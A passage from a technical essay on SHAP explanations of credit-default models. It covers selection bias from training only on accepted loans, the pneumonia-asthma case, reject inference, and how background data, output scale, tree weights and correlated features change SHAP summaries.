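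Suppose half of all applicants have a low income, and half have a guarantee, meaning that someone else has promised to repay the loan if the applicant cannot. Income and guarantees are independent, so each combination makes up a quarter of the applicants. The lender accepts all high earners but accepts low earners only if they have a guarantee.

| Income | Guarantee | Default rate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
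| Low | No | 20% | Reject |
| Low | Yes | 4% | Accept |
| High | No | 10% | Accept |
| High | Yes | 2% | Accept |

Among all applicants, 12 per cent of low earners default, compared with 6 per cent of high earners. Among accepted borrowers, only 4 per cent of low earners default, compared with 6 per cent of high earners, because all the accepted low earners have a guarantee and only half the accepted high earners do. Yet low income doubles the default rate both among applicants with a guarantee and among those without one.

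A logistic regression fitted to the accepted loans, with income as its only feature, gives low income a coefficient of −0.43. The coefficient would be +0.76 if the model were fitted to all applicants. A third of the accepted borrowers are low earners, so with these borrowers as the background data, the SHAP value of income is about −0.28 for a low earner and +0.14 for a high earner. The beeswarm plot accurately shows that low income reduces the model's predicted risk, but this pattern is an artefact of training only on accepted loans.

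Adding the guarantee to the model corrects the direction of the income effect. The coefficient of low income becomes +0.71, and the model predicts a default rate of 18.5 per cent for low earners without a guarantee, although the training data contain no such borrowers. This is close to the true 20 per cent only because the two effects in the example are nearly additive on the log-odds scale, which the lender could not have checked from accepted loans.

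The reversal also depends on how strictly the lender applies its rule. If it accepted a random one in seven of the low earners who had no guarantee, accepted low earners would default at 6 per cent, the same rate as high earners, and income would seem not to matter. If it accepted more of them, the effect of income would appear in the right direction but still look too small.

### Why more accepted loans do not help

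With 3,000 accepted loans, the lender would see low earners default about 2 percentage points less often than high earners, with a standard error of 0.8 points. With 300,000 loans, the difference stays at about 2 points but the standard error falls to 0.08, so the lender becomes more certain of the reversed pattern. Retraining on new samples of accepted loans would reproduce the pattern, and a test set of accepted loans would show it too.

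Banasik and Crook (2007), in *Reject Inference, Augmentation and Sample Selection*, explain when a model can be trained on accepted loans alone. If the lender chose applicants using only features that the new model also uses, accepted and rejected applicants with the same features have the same risk of default. Statisticians call the rejected applicants' unknown outcomes "missing at random". A logistic regression fitted to the accepted loans then has no selection bias, provided the same formula relates features to default risk for all applicants.

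The outcomes are "missing not at random" if the lender based its decisions on something that affects default but is left out of the new model. Banasik and Crook give the example of a county court judgment, a British court order to pay a debt. A lender may reject applicants who have one, then leave the judgment out of its next model. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) adds that staff may overrule the scorecard for reasons they do not record, or the lender may lose access to an old feature because of privacy rules or a change of data provider.

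### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known case of a reversed pattern comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s, a research project built models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One model produced readable rules, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that these patients usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

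The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but the researchers judged them too risky to use on patients. If the rules contained the asthma pattern, the networks had surely learned it too, perhaps along with similar patterns that nobody could see. The researchers chose logistic regression instead because, although it had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, they could see and change the coefficient.

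Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. Their model predicted the log-odds of death by adding up one curve per feature, plus terms for a few pairs of features. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably because those patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The study did not use SHAP, but SHAP would have shown the same pattern. Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so apart from the pair terms, its height is the feature's SHAP value with those patients as the background data.

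The explanation for the asthma pattern is a clinical judgement that the data cannot confirm, because none of the dataset's 46 features records treatment. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract about the project, the doctors said only that the pattern was probably real and that most of these patients had probably been admitted immediately. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) predicts that a model retrained with a feature for this care would probably show asthma raising the risk, just as adding the guarantee corrected the direction of income's effect.

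The lender's decisions kept some applicants out of the data, while the hospital's care changed the outcomes of patients who were in it. Adding outcomes for the rejected applicants would correct the lender's model. To correct its model, the hospital would need outcomes for asthma patients who received ordinary care, but doctors cannot ethically withhold intensive care to collect that data.

Lenders also make decisions about the people they accept, such as what interest rate to charge. *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (2026) examined a default model that used the interest rate but not income. Among high earners who defaulted after the model had classed them as safe, the interest rate had a mean SHAP value of −0.355, by far the largest reduction from any feature. Among all borrowers who defaulted, high earners had slightly lower rates than low earners (a median of 14.5 per cent against 15.3).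 The study concludes that the model had learned the underwriters' trust in high earners through the rates they set. This is plausible, but some features were bound to have strongly negative values in a group of defaulters whom the model had classed as safe. Low rates also went with low predicted risk, which is the usual direction.

### What happened when lenders accepted everyone

Few lenders know whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Banasik and Crook had data from a lender that occasionally accepted almost everyone and recorded whom it would normally have turned down. The normal rule would have accepted about two thirds of the 12,208 applicants. Models trained only on those two thirds predicted repayment among all applicants as accurately as models trained on everyone. Nearly 30 per cent of the normally accepted applicants were bad payers, so these models had many bad payers to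 learn from.

Banasik and Crook then simulated a much stricter lender, which accepted only the best-scoring fifth of the English and Welsh applicants. A model trained on this fifth classified 70.2 per cent of all applicants correctly, against 73.7 per cent for one trained on everyone. Predicting that everyone would repay was right for 66.6 per cent. Setting the cut-off between good and bad payers to reflect the default rate of all applicants recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy, so the model's main fault was underestimating risk in general. The strict lender's training set also contained only 139 bad payers, against 2,153 in the full set, so some of the loss may come from this shortage and not from selection.

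Kozodoi and colleagues found a much larger difference between accepted borrowers and other applicants in data on small loans in Spain from Monedo, an online lender. Of 39,579 accepted borrowers, 39 per cent were bad payers, meaning they fell behind for at least three months in a row. Monedo had also approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have rejected, and 66 per cent of these applicants were bad payers.

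Kozodoi and colleagues fitted one logistic regression to the accepted loans and another to the randomly approved ones, then compared the coefficients of the five most important features. Some coefficients differed in size, and one had the opposite sign. Among these studies, this comes closest to documenting a reversal in lending, but it is weak evidence. They do not name the feature, and their significance tests concern the data, not the coefficients. They also allowed correlations of up to 0.95 between features. With features that strongly correlated and only 1,967 loans, a coefficient can easily change sign by chance.

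Their simulation tested whether collecting more accepted loans solves the problem. In each of 500 rounds, a scorecard accepted about 15 of 100 new applicants, and the lender retrained it on all the loans accepted so far. A second model was trained on the outcomes of all applicants, including those rejected. Among the applicants each model rated safest, the default rate was on average 6 percentage points higher for the model trained only on accepted loans. That model improved as loans accumulated, but it never performed as well as the model trained on everyone.

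This gap arose because the accepted loans included hardly any applicants of some common types. It did not come from a hidden guarantee, since both models had access to every feature that affected default. A test on accepted loans would not have revealed the problem, because it gave a default rate of about 1.4 per cent when the true rate was about 21 per cent.

Barakova, Glennon and Palvia, in *Sample selection bias in acquisition credit scoring models*, used a nationally representative sample of credit bureau records and also found that ignoring rejected applicants significantly affects forecast accuracy. The effect ranges from none under the lenient rule that Banasik and Crook studied to large under strict ones. These figures don't measure how often a feature changes direction, and a model with many features can lose little accuracy even if it gets the direction of one wrong.

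### Estimating the outcomes of rejected applicants

Reject inference methods try to correct a credit model for the missing outcomes of rejected applicants. Several of them would not change the reversal in the income example.

One method uses the accepted-only model to label the rejected applicants, then retrains on everyone. In the example, that model gives every rejected low earner a 4 per cent risk of default, so the retrained model learns the same rate. Another method, augmentation, gives more weight to accepted borrowers who had a low chance of acceptance. Half of the low earners were accepted, so each accepted one would count twice, but their default rate would still be 4 per cent.

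Parcelling instead assumes that rejected applicants are riskier than accepted ones with the same score, by a factor the analyst chooses. In the example, any factor above 2 would restore the right direction, and the true factor is 5. The analyst can't estimate this factor from the accepted loans and would have to get it from another source.

Other methods, based on the work of the economist James Heckman, model acceptance and default together. They look for a correlation between the parts of each that the features do not explain. Banasik and Crook point out that these methods cannot help if the lender followed its rule exactly, as in the example, because the features then fully explain acceptance.

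For the simulated strict lender, the Heckman-type model made almost no difference, and augmentation made the predictions worse because of how it weighted the accepted applicants. In one group of 4,641 applicants with a very low estimated chance of acceptance, the 37 who were accepted were weighted to represent the whole group. Only 6 of these 37 (16 per cent) were bad payers, compared with 39 per cent of all rejected applicants. Like the low earners with a guarantee, people who are accepted despite a low estimated chance may not be representative of those the lender rejects.

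Kozodoi and colleagues had more success with a method that leaves out the rejected applicants least like the accepted borrowers and, of the rest, labels only those whose predicted risk is very high or very low. On the randomly approved loans, this method raised the probability that the model ranks a bad payer as riskier than a good one from 0.798 to 0.817. Labelling every rejected applicant as bad lowered that probability to 0.668. In the simulation, their method recovered about a quarter of the loss from selection, and they conclude that reject inference has only modest potential to improve scorecards.

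*The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) reproduces a published correction for a German bank that received 9,780 applications and accepted 4,000, of which 169 defaulted. The calculation was sound, but the paper makes the more basic objection that the data do not identify the bias the correction is meant to remove. In the income example, too, the accepted loans would look the same whether the rejected low earners would have defaulted at 4 per cent or 20. Only outside evidence, such as loans approved at random, can distinguish the two cases.

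### Mixing periods or groups of borrowers

A feature's apparent effect can also reverse without any hidden approval rule, if the training data combine periods with different levels of risk. For example, a lender's large loans might default more often than its small ones in both a boom (4 per cent against 2) and a recession (12 per cent against 8). Large loans might make up 80 per cent of its loans in the boom but only 20 per cent in the recession, when the lender would be more cautious.

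| Share of loans from the boom | Small loans that default | Large loans that default |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.8% | 4.2% |
| 50% | 6.8% | 5.6% |

A model trained without the period as a feature would learn that large loans are riskier from the first mix and safer from the second, though the risks within each period are the same in both. Mixing groups, such as salaried and self-employed borrowers, can cause the same reversal. A reversal caused by the mix of periods is easier to find than one caused by a missing guarantee, because the lender knows the date of each loan and can compare large and small loans within each period.

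Reliable studies of such a reversal in real credit data seem scarce. In a hospital model studied by Lundberg and colleagues, the feature for atrial fibrillation went from reducing the model's errors to increasing them, which shows that a learned pattern can go out of date. It does not show whether the feature's true relation to the outcome changed direction.

### When a reversed pattern is good enough

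The model in the income example is arguably correct, because the lender only has loans with accepted borrowers, and among them low earners do default less often than high earners. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, takes a similar view of the pneumonia model. He calls it correct for actuarial use, and so good for a health insurer, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

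I agree with the objection when the lender wants to forecast losses on loans that have passed its rule. For 3,000 such loans, the model predicts 160 defaults, which is right on average. The model can also help set reserves or interest rates for future loans, as long as the lender keeps the same rule and the same kinds of people apply.

The model is unsuitable for deciding whom to accept. If the lender concluded from the SHAP summary that low earners were safe and stopped asking them for a guarantee, 12 per cent of them would default, three times the rate the model predicts. The lender's overall default rate would rise from 5.3 to 9 per cent. The summary would also be a poor basis for advising applicants, since a lower income would not make them more likely to repay.

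In *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023) point out that the pneumonia model estimated how likely patients were to survive with the usual hospital care, but its users wanted to know how likely they were to survive if sent home. They therefore criticise Caruana and colleagues for proposing to edit the asthma term. The edit would remove the most visible error, but the rest of the model would still reflect survival with hospital care. Likewise, a constraint that stops low income from reducing the predicted risk would make the lender's SHAP summary look more sensible, but the model would still have learned nothing about low earners without a guarantee.

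## How background data, output scale and explained cases change the summary of one model

An analyst can change the signs and the ranking in a SHAP summary without retraining the model, by changing the background data, the output scale (probability or log-odds) or the cases explained. When defaults are rare, these choices matter a great deal because the analyst can include few defaulters or many, and defaulters differ from other borrowers.

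### Moving the zero point

Suppose a linear model predicts default using card utilisation, the share of a borrower's credit limit in use, rescaled so that non-defaulters average 0 and defaulters average 2. If utilisation has a coefficient of 1 on the log-odds scale, its SHAP value is the applicant's rescaled utilisation minus the background mean. If 2 per cent of the background cases are defaulters, the mean is 0.04, and an applicant with a rescaled utilisation of 0.5 gets a SHAP value of +0.46. If 50 per cent are defaulters, the mean is 1 and the same applicant gets −0.50.

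Both values are correct, because the applicant uses more of her limit than the average borrower but less than the average in an even mix of defaulters and non-defaulters. Her SHAP value for utilisation falls by 0.96 and utilisation's share of the base value rises by the same amount, so her predicted probability doesn't change.

In the beeswarm plot, every dot in the utilisation row moves 0.96 to the left. One more unit of utilisation still adds 1 to the SHAP value, so the red dots stay to the right of the blue ones and the colours still show the right direction. But if utilisation follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in each class, and 2 per cent of the explained borrowers default, the share of positive dots falls from about 49 per cent with the first background to about 17 per cent with the second. A reader who counts dots on each side of zero might therefore conclude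 from the second plot that utilisation mostly protects borrowers from default.

A simple rule covers other models too, provided the explainer fills in absent features independently of those present. Each SHAP value is then an average over the background cases. Lundberg and colleagues use this property in a version of their tree algorithm that compares the applicant with one background case at a time and averages the results. Let $\phi^N$ be a feature's SHAP value with only non-defaulters in the background, and $\phi^D$ its value with only defaulters. If defaulters make up a share $\pi$ of the background, the SHAP value is

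$$\phi(\pi)=(1-\pi)\,\phi^N+\pi\,\phi^D$$

For the applicant above, $\phi^N$ is +0.5 and $\phi^D$ is −1.5, so the sign changes when defaulters reach 25 per cent of the background. A change in the class mix can reverse a feature's sign only if $\phi^N$ and $\phi^D$ have opposite signs. In a linear model, this means the applicant's feature value lies between the averages of the two groups. An applicant with a utilisation of 3 gets a positive SHAP value at any mix.

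### One defaulter, three backgrounds

In *Do Not Explain Without Context*, Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021) found that changing the background data changed the explanation of a single prediction. They used a boosted-tree model with ten features, trained on the public Give Me Some Credit dataset, and explained its prediction for an applicant who had defaulted, although that prediction was close to the median. Monthly income was the most important feature when the background was all applicants or only those who had repaid. When the background was only defaulters, income ranked below utilisation and the number of payments at least 90 days late, and the contribution of utilisation changed sign.

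The explanations based on all applicants looked much like those based on payers alone, and Woźnica and colleagues attributed this to the class imbalance. The formula supports their explanation, because $\phi(\pi)$ stays close to $\phi^N$ when $\pi$ is small.

The direction of the reversal is less clear. Woźnica and colleagues report that utilisation had a negative effect when they compared the applicant with defaulters and a positive one otherwise. This is expected if the model's output is the risk of default, as in the utilisation example. However, they describe the output inconsistently. They first say that the model predicts the probability of delinquency, but later say that monthly income lowered this applicant's probability of paying. If the plotted output was the probability of paying, the signs for utilisation look the wrong way round.

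They also give an invented linear example, in which a customer's wages raise her credit score relative to the whole population but lower it relative to payers. The printed numbers cannot produce this result, because her wages of 35 are below the average of both defaulters (40) and payers (60). Swapping the labels of wages and savings fixes the example. Her wages are then 40, the averages are 25 for defaulters and 75 for payers, and each unit of wages adds 5/3 to the score. Wages therefore contribute −58 relative to payers and about +8 relative to a population in which 80 per cent default.

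This reversal occurs only if more than 70 per cent of the population defaults. At most lenders' default rates, the sign would be the same whether the customer was compared with everyone or only with payers. In practice, the bigger risk is a background with artificially balanced classes, which often comes from reusing the training data for convenience.

### How a rare feature climbs the ranking

The class mix can also change which feature ranks first. Suppose the model has a flag for a past default, with a coefficient of 3, and 1 per cent of non-defaulters and 40 per cent of defaulters have the flag. The share of all borrowers with the flag is then 1.8 per cent in a group with 2 per cent defaulters and 20.5 per cent in a group with 50 per cent defaulters.

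For comparison, suppose loan term has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.40 and the same distribution among defaulters and non-defaulters. Such a feature can still matter to the model once the other features are fixed. In the table, the background and the explained cases vary separately.

| Defaulters in the background | Defaulters among the explained cases | Mean absolute SHAP value of past default | Mean absolute SHAP value of loan term |
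|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 2% | 50% | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 2% | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.98 | 0.40 |

Balancing either the background data or the explained cases ranks past default above loan term. Balancing both makes past default's average absolute SHAP value more than nine times as large, although its coefficient remains 3.

The two middle rows have the same average but very different beeswarm plots. When only the explained cases are balanced, about a fifth of the dots lie near +2.95 and the rest just below zero. When only the background is balanced, 98 per cent of the dots lie at −0.62 and a few at +2.39, so nearly every borrower appears to benefit from having no past default. This happens because so many people in the comparison group have defaulted before.

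A mean absolute value of 0.10 suits a lender that wants to know how much past default moves the scores of its ordinary borrowers. As in the earlier bankruptcy example, though, the average hides a large effect on a few people. A ranking should come with the share of defaulters in both the background data and the explained cases.

### Log-odds and probabilities

When an analyst switches from log-odds to probabilities, the size of an effect starts to depend on how risky the borrower already is. A small step on the log-odds scale changes the probability by about $p(1-p)$ times the step, where $p$ is the borrower's current predicted probability. A feature that adds 0.1 to the log-odds therefore raises the probability by about 0.2 percentage points for a borrower at 2 per cent and about 2.5 points for a borrower at 50 per cent.

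The change of scale also makes features appear to interact. In one example, the background is a single borrower with a utilisation of 0, no past default and a predicted probability of 2 per cent. Two applicants both have a utilisation of 1, but only one has a past default. On the log-odds scale, utilisation has a SHAP value of +1 for both. On the probability scale, its SHAP value is 3.3 percentage points for the applicant without a past default and 13.4 points for the other.

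A probability beeswarm would therefore show dots of the same colour spread out along the utilisation row. The model adds the two effects on the log-odds scale, and the spread comes from converting their sum into a probability, although readers usually take such a spread as a sign that the feature interacts with others.

Ranking features on the probability scale suits a lender that has to set money aside for losses, because the lender cares most about risky borrowers, whose probabilities move most. Log-odds are better for an analyst comparing what two models learned, especially if one was trained on balanced data and therefore has a higher intercept.

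SHAP's default output scale depends on the type of model. According to its documentation, the explainer for trees uses log-odds for boosted-tree classifiers built with XGBoost or LightGBM, and probabilities for random forests built with scikit-learn. An analyst who uses the defaults to compare a boosted model with a forest is therefore comparing SHAP values on different scales.

The analyst also cannot simply convert a finished plot from log-odds to probabilities. Lundberg and colleagues note that there is no simple way to adjust SHAP values exactly for a non-linear transformation of the output. The logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability, can be applied to the sum of the base value and all the SHAP values. Applying it to a single SHAP value is meaningless, because a value of zero, which means the feature has no effect, would become 50 per cent.

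Converting a SHAP base value from log-odds to a probability can mislead, because the base value is an average of log-odds over the background cases. If half of those cases have a predicted probability of 2 per cent and half 50 per cent, the average probability is 26 per cent, but the average log-odds converts to only 12.5 per cent. An analyst who compares the converted base value with the portfolio's default rate may therefore see a discrepancy even if the model is perfectly calibrated.

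### The background stored in the trees

TreeExplainer, SHAP's program for explaining tree models, works even when the analyst supplies no background data. Since version 0.47, it has had an automatic setting that uses the supplied background if there is one and the "tree path dependent" method otherwise. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, call this method the most widely used variant of SHAP for trees.

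The method passes the applicant through each tree. Where the tree splits on a feature that is present, it follows the applicant's branch. Where the feature is absent, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each branch by the share of training data that went down it. The model stores these weights, so the training set serves as the reference.

In a tree that splits only on past default, 1.8 per cent of training cases go down the flagged branch when 2 per cent of the training set are defaulters, and 20.5 per cent do when the set is balanced. If the lender balanced its training data, the balancing therefore affects the SHAP values, even when the analyst explains only real applicants and believes the calculation uses no background data.

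Campbell, Roder and colleagues (2021), in *Exact Shapley Values for Local and Model-True Explanations of Decision Tree Ensembles*, write out how Shapley values depend on training counts for a small tree. In a lending version of their example, the tree first splits on past default. It then uses one feature for people who have not defaulted and a different one, such as the number of credit cards, for people who have. Every leaf predicts either −1 or +1.

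An applicant without a past default never reaches the split on cards, so her number of cards doesn't affect her prediction. It can still get a nonzero SHAP value, because the method follows the other branch whenever it treats the past-default feature as absent. If her number of cards would lead to the +1 leaf on that branch, Campbell and colleagues' expression simplifies to the share of all training cases in the branch's −1 leaf. If that leaf holds half the people with a past default, the SHAP value is about 0.009 with the original mix and 0.10 with the balanced one, although the tree's predictions are identical.

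Campbell and colleagues think such a feature should get zero, and propose a method that guarantees it. The non-zero value can be defended as part of a comparison with other borrowers, because cards do matter for some of them. Supplying a background doesn't remove it. In this example, using the training set as the background gives cards the same value as supplying no background, and Campbell and colleagues generally found the two methods nearly identical. But their simulated classes were equal in size, so the comparison provides little evidence about imbalanced data.

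Another weakness of the path-dependent method, as Wettenstein and colleagues note, is that it can give different explanations for equivalent trees, because the branch weights depend on how a tree arranges its splits.

#### What XGBoost stores

SHAP's documentation describes the weights as numbers of training examples, but XGBoost does not store these counts. Tianqi Chen's *tree_model.h* (2019), a file in XGBoost's source code, lists the statistics kept for each tree node, and the only one that measures how much data reached the node is the "sum of hessian values". For a classifier, the hessians are the same $p(1-p)$ weights, based on the predictions so far, that XGBoost uses for its minimum branch size.

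In the Stack Overflow question *how is xgboost cover calculated*, dataShrimp asked why the first node of a model trained on 6,513 cases had a cover value of 1,628.25. This is exactly a quarter of the number of cases, as it should be if every prediction starts at 50 per cent. In another Stack Overflow thread, *internal node predictions of xgboost model*, Zelazny7 weighted branches by these stored values and exactly reproduced the approximate feature contributions that XGBoost reports. TreeExplainer uses XGBoost's own code for path-dependent explanations of XGBoost models, according to Wettenstein and colleagues, so the stored values affect SHAP plots too.

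In later trees, the weights can differ greatly from the head counts. Suppose the predictions are close to the true default rates in the original data, 45 per cent for people with a past default and 1.2 per cent for everyone else. A flagged borrower then has a weight of about 0.25 and any other borrower about 0.012. A new split on past default would give the flagged branch 27 per cent of the weight, although it holds only 1.8 per cent of borrowers. In that tree, the flag's mean absolute SHAP value over ordinary borrowers would be about eight times what head counts would give.

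Balancing the training data would reverse the distortion. Flagged borrowers would then default at a rate of 98 per cent, and the model's predictions for them would be so close to certain that each borrower would carry very little weight. The flagged branch would contain 20.5 per cent of the borrowers but get about 2.5 per cent of the weight. The size of the effect in a whole model depends on how many trees resemble this one. In early trees, which are built while all predictions are still similar, the weights stay closer to the number of borrowers in each branch. Whether or not the data are balanced, the reference matches neither the training sample nor the lender's applicants.

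LightGBM's table of tree nodes contains ordinary counts of observations, according to a copy of its documentation on Quantargo. For scikit-learn's forests, SHAP's Python code reads weighted counts, so class weights can shift the reference even without resampling. An analyst can avoid all these differences by supplying background data. SHAP's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 randomly chosen cases, and computing time grows in proportion to their number.

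TreeExplainer can explain probabilities for models whose trees add up log-odds, such as XGBoost classifiers, only if it is given background data. Someone who makes a log-odds plot without a background and then a probability plot with one has changed both the background and the scale. Comparing the plots shows the effect of the scale alone only if both use the same background.

### Changes far away from the applicant

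Another objection to supplying background data is that cases unlike the applicant can affect her explanation. Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *VARSHAP* using simulated patients with two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, divided into groups A, B and C. In one dataset, the outcome was $X_1+0.2X_2$ for everyone. In another, it was $X_1-0.05X_1X_2$ for group C and unchanged for groups A and B.

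At the centre of group A, the relation between features and outcome was the same in both datasets. For a patient there, SHAP nevertheless gave $X_2$ a positive value in the first dataset and a negative one in the second. The sign also changed when SHAP was applied to the true formulas instead of trained neural networks, so faulty training was not the cause.

SHAP measures how the patient's prediction differs from the average prediction over the background data. Group C is part of that background, so when the model's predictions for group C change, the patient's explanation can change too. Gajewski and colleagues call this an inherent flaw of SHAP. It is a flaw if the aim is to learn how the model responds to small changes near the patient. Similarly, if a lender retrained its model after mortgage default patterns changed, the explanation of a car loan could also change.

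VARSHAP, an alternative to SHAP, slightly varies the features of the case being explained around their actual values. It measures how much the variance of the output falls when each feature is fixed at its actual value, then divides the reduction among the features using Shapley's rule. For the patient in group A, the VARSHAP and LIME results were much more consistent between the two datasets than the SHAP results.

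VARSHAP cannot replace SHAP in a global summary that shows direction. In a linear model, a feature's VARSHAP value depends on the square of its coefficient, so two features that vary equally get the same value even if one raises risk as much as the other lowers it. Each feature's value in such a model is also the same for every applicant.

VARSHAP also depends partly on the class mix, because it sets the size of the small changes by each feature's variance in the training data. In the invented credit model, balancing the training set would raise the variance of utilisation from about 1.08 to 2 and that of past default from 0.017 to 0.163. With the same coefficients, VARSHAP's value for past default would grow more than ninefold. Gajewski and colleagues did not test this, because they changed the relation between features and outcome rather than the mix of cases.

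A comparison of VARSHAP and SHAP on three real datasets, none about credit, averaged each method's rank over several quality measures. The best versions of VARSHAP had an average rank of 3.39, against 3.74 for SHAP with background cases drawn from the data. SHAP did better on most measures of faithfulness, and VARSHAP did better on robustness and simplicity. When SHAP used zeros as its background instead, its average rank worsened to 4.86, a larger difference than the one between VARSHAP and SHAP with background cases from the data.

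### Which question each background answers

The applicant with a utilisation of 0.5 has four defensible SHAP values, each for a different comparison:

| Background data | SHAP value of utilisation | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Typical applicants, 2% defaulters | +0.46 | Why does her score differ from that of our usual applicants? |
| Non-defaulters only | +0.50 | Why does it differ from that of people who repay? |
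| Defaulters only | −1.50 | Why does it differ from that of people who default? |
| Half defaulters, half non-defaulters | −0.50 | Why does it differ from an average that counts both groups equally? |

A background that resembles the applicants a lender will score suits most uses of a global summary. SHAP then measures each case from the average prediction the lender will see, and ranking features across typical applicants shows which ones move their scores most. If the summary is about deciding whom to accept, the background should include the kinds of applicants the lender rejects.

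Woźnica and colleagues recommend the payers-only background for a customer who asks what she must do to get a loan. This suits her question better than an average over everyone, but it still compares her with a typical payer rather than with the lender's cut-off. In their example with the labels corrected, her score is 90 and the average payer's is 165. If the cut-off were 120, she would need 30 more points, but SHAP would divide the 75-point gap to the average payer among the features. It also would not show which feature she could change.

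Analysts can choose the comparison group by features as well as outcomes. In a model of footballers' market value, Woźnica and colleagues found that a goalkeeper's reflexes raised his predicted value relative to all players, raised it less relative to other goalkeepers, and lowered it relative to the best goalkeepers. A lender might likewise learn more about a self-employed applicant by comparing them with other self-employed people.

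A balanced background is useful for studying how the model separates defaulters from payers, because payers would otherwise dominate the comparison. Some analysts balance the data for this reason, as in the BalanceSHAP method. Balancing also ensures that a small background includes defaulters. When 2 per cent of cases are defaulters, about 13 per cent of random backgrounds of 100 cases contain none. But the lender never meets a group that is half defaulters, and the signs of the resulting SHAP values are easy to misread. Showing the payers-only and defaulters-only values side by side keeps the contrast, and the formula above then gives the value for any other mix.

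Two backgrounds can have the same default rate and still not be equivalent. Woźnica and colleagues altered a heart-disease dataset so that each feature's distribution stayed almost the same, but a clear upward trend in a partial dependence plot of the same model disappeared. They did not repeat this with SHAP, but SHAP also averages the model's output over chosen data. They conclude that an auditor should specify the data in advance, and they suggest the training data as a good choice because it is directly linked to the model. If a lender had balanced its training data, following that advice would give the card debt of the applicant in the table a value of −0.50, and the auditor might conclude that the debt counted in her favour.

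## Correlated features and what averaging hides

Companies with high debt relative to their assets usually also have high debt relative to their earnings. When SHAP treats one of these ratios as absent, it can take a replacement value from any company in the background data, or only from those whose other ratio is similar. This choice can determine which ratio gets credit for a prediction, and skewed data affect the two methods differently.

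### Two ways to fill in an absent feature

Filling in absent features independently, as in the earlier linear examples, gives the interventional version of SHAP. The conditional version, which some researchers call observational, uses the values that absent features tend to have alongside the present ones. If $X$ is a randomly drawn case and $\bar S$ is the set of absent features, the two versions average the model's output as follows:

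$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\,[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})]\qquad\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\,[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$$

Suppose a bankruptcy model adds 1 to the log-odds for each standard deviation of the debt-to-assets ratio and does not use the debt-to-earnings ratio. Both ratios follow a normal distribution, with a correlation of 0.8. One company has an average debt-to-assets ratio, but its debt-to-earnings ratio is 2 standard deviations above average. Its predicted log-odds equal the base value, and interventional SHAP gives both ratios a value of zero.

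In the conditional version, a company with this debt-to-earnings ratio has an expected debt-to-assets ratio 1.6 standard deviations above average. If debt-to-earnings comes first, it therefore gets a credit of 1.6. If it comes second, the model already has the ratio it uses, and the credit is zero. The unused ratio ends up with a SHAP value of +0.8 and the used one with −0.8. Over many companies, the mean absolute SHAP values are:

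| Version | Debt to assets (used) | Debt to earnings (unused) |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.80 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Conditional SHAP values can also reverse the apparent direction of a feature's effect. If the model subtracted 0.3 for each standard deviation of debt-to-earnings, the interventional beeswarm plot would show this odd negative effect. In the conditional plot, the SHAP value of debt-to-earnings would rise by about 0.2 per standard deviation, because high values tend to occur with high debt-to-assets. The conditional plot would look sensible but hide the negative coefficient, which a credit officer would want to question.

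Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version and proposed the interventional one as an approximation for independent features. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the interventional version is the right definition. They distinguish the facts about a company from the numbers entered into the model. The facts may influence one another, but only the entered numbers cause the output. Changing the number in one field doesn't change the others, so the features that are not set keep their usual joint distribution. Averaging over that distribution gives exactly $v_{\text{int}}$, which can therefore be calculated without knowing how a company's debt, assets and earnings affect one another.

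Janzing and colleagues also tested conditional and interventional SHAP values on linear models, measuring error against $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, which is the interventional SHAP value. The conditional values had larger errors, but this shows only how far apart the two versions are and does not establish which is right.

Neither version describes what would happen if the company repaid some debt, which would change both ratios. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes another version for such questions. It includes the causal relations among the features, which the analyst must know.

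### Loan applicants and cancer genes

Chen and colleagues think the choice depends on whether the analyst wants to explain the model or learn about the world. To study the first case, they used a logistic regression that predicted default on Lending Club loans. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, then replaced up to ten of the features' values with their averages, one after another, and recorded how far the predicted log-odds of default fell. The log-odds fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking.

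This result follows largely from the arithmetic, as Chen and colleagues partly explain. In a linear model, setting a feature to its average changes the log-odds by exactly its interventional SHAP value, so no other ranking could do better at each step. The experiment shows that the conditional ranking wastes steps on features that barely affect the model, but not that applicants could make these changes or could change one feature without affecting the others.

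For the second purpose, they took real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a lasso, a linear regression that keeps only a few features, usually one from each correlated group. Here the conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes, because it gave some credit to genes that the lasso had dropped in favour of a correlated one.

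The interventional version did about as well with an elastic net in place of the lasso, because an elastic net spreads its coefficients over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. A lender who wants to know which of several correlated ratios carry information about default can therefore change the model and keep the interventional version.

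### Borrowers who could not exist

The interventional version has a different weakness. It combines one company's debt-to-assets ratio with another's debt-to-earnings ratio, and some of the resulting companies could hardly exist. The training data contains nothing like them, so the model's output for them may be arbitrary.

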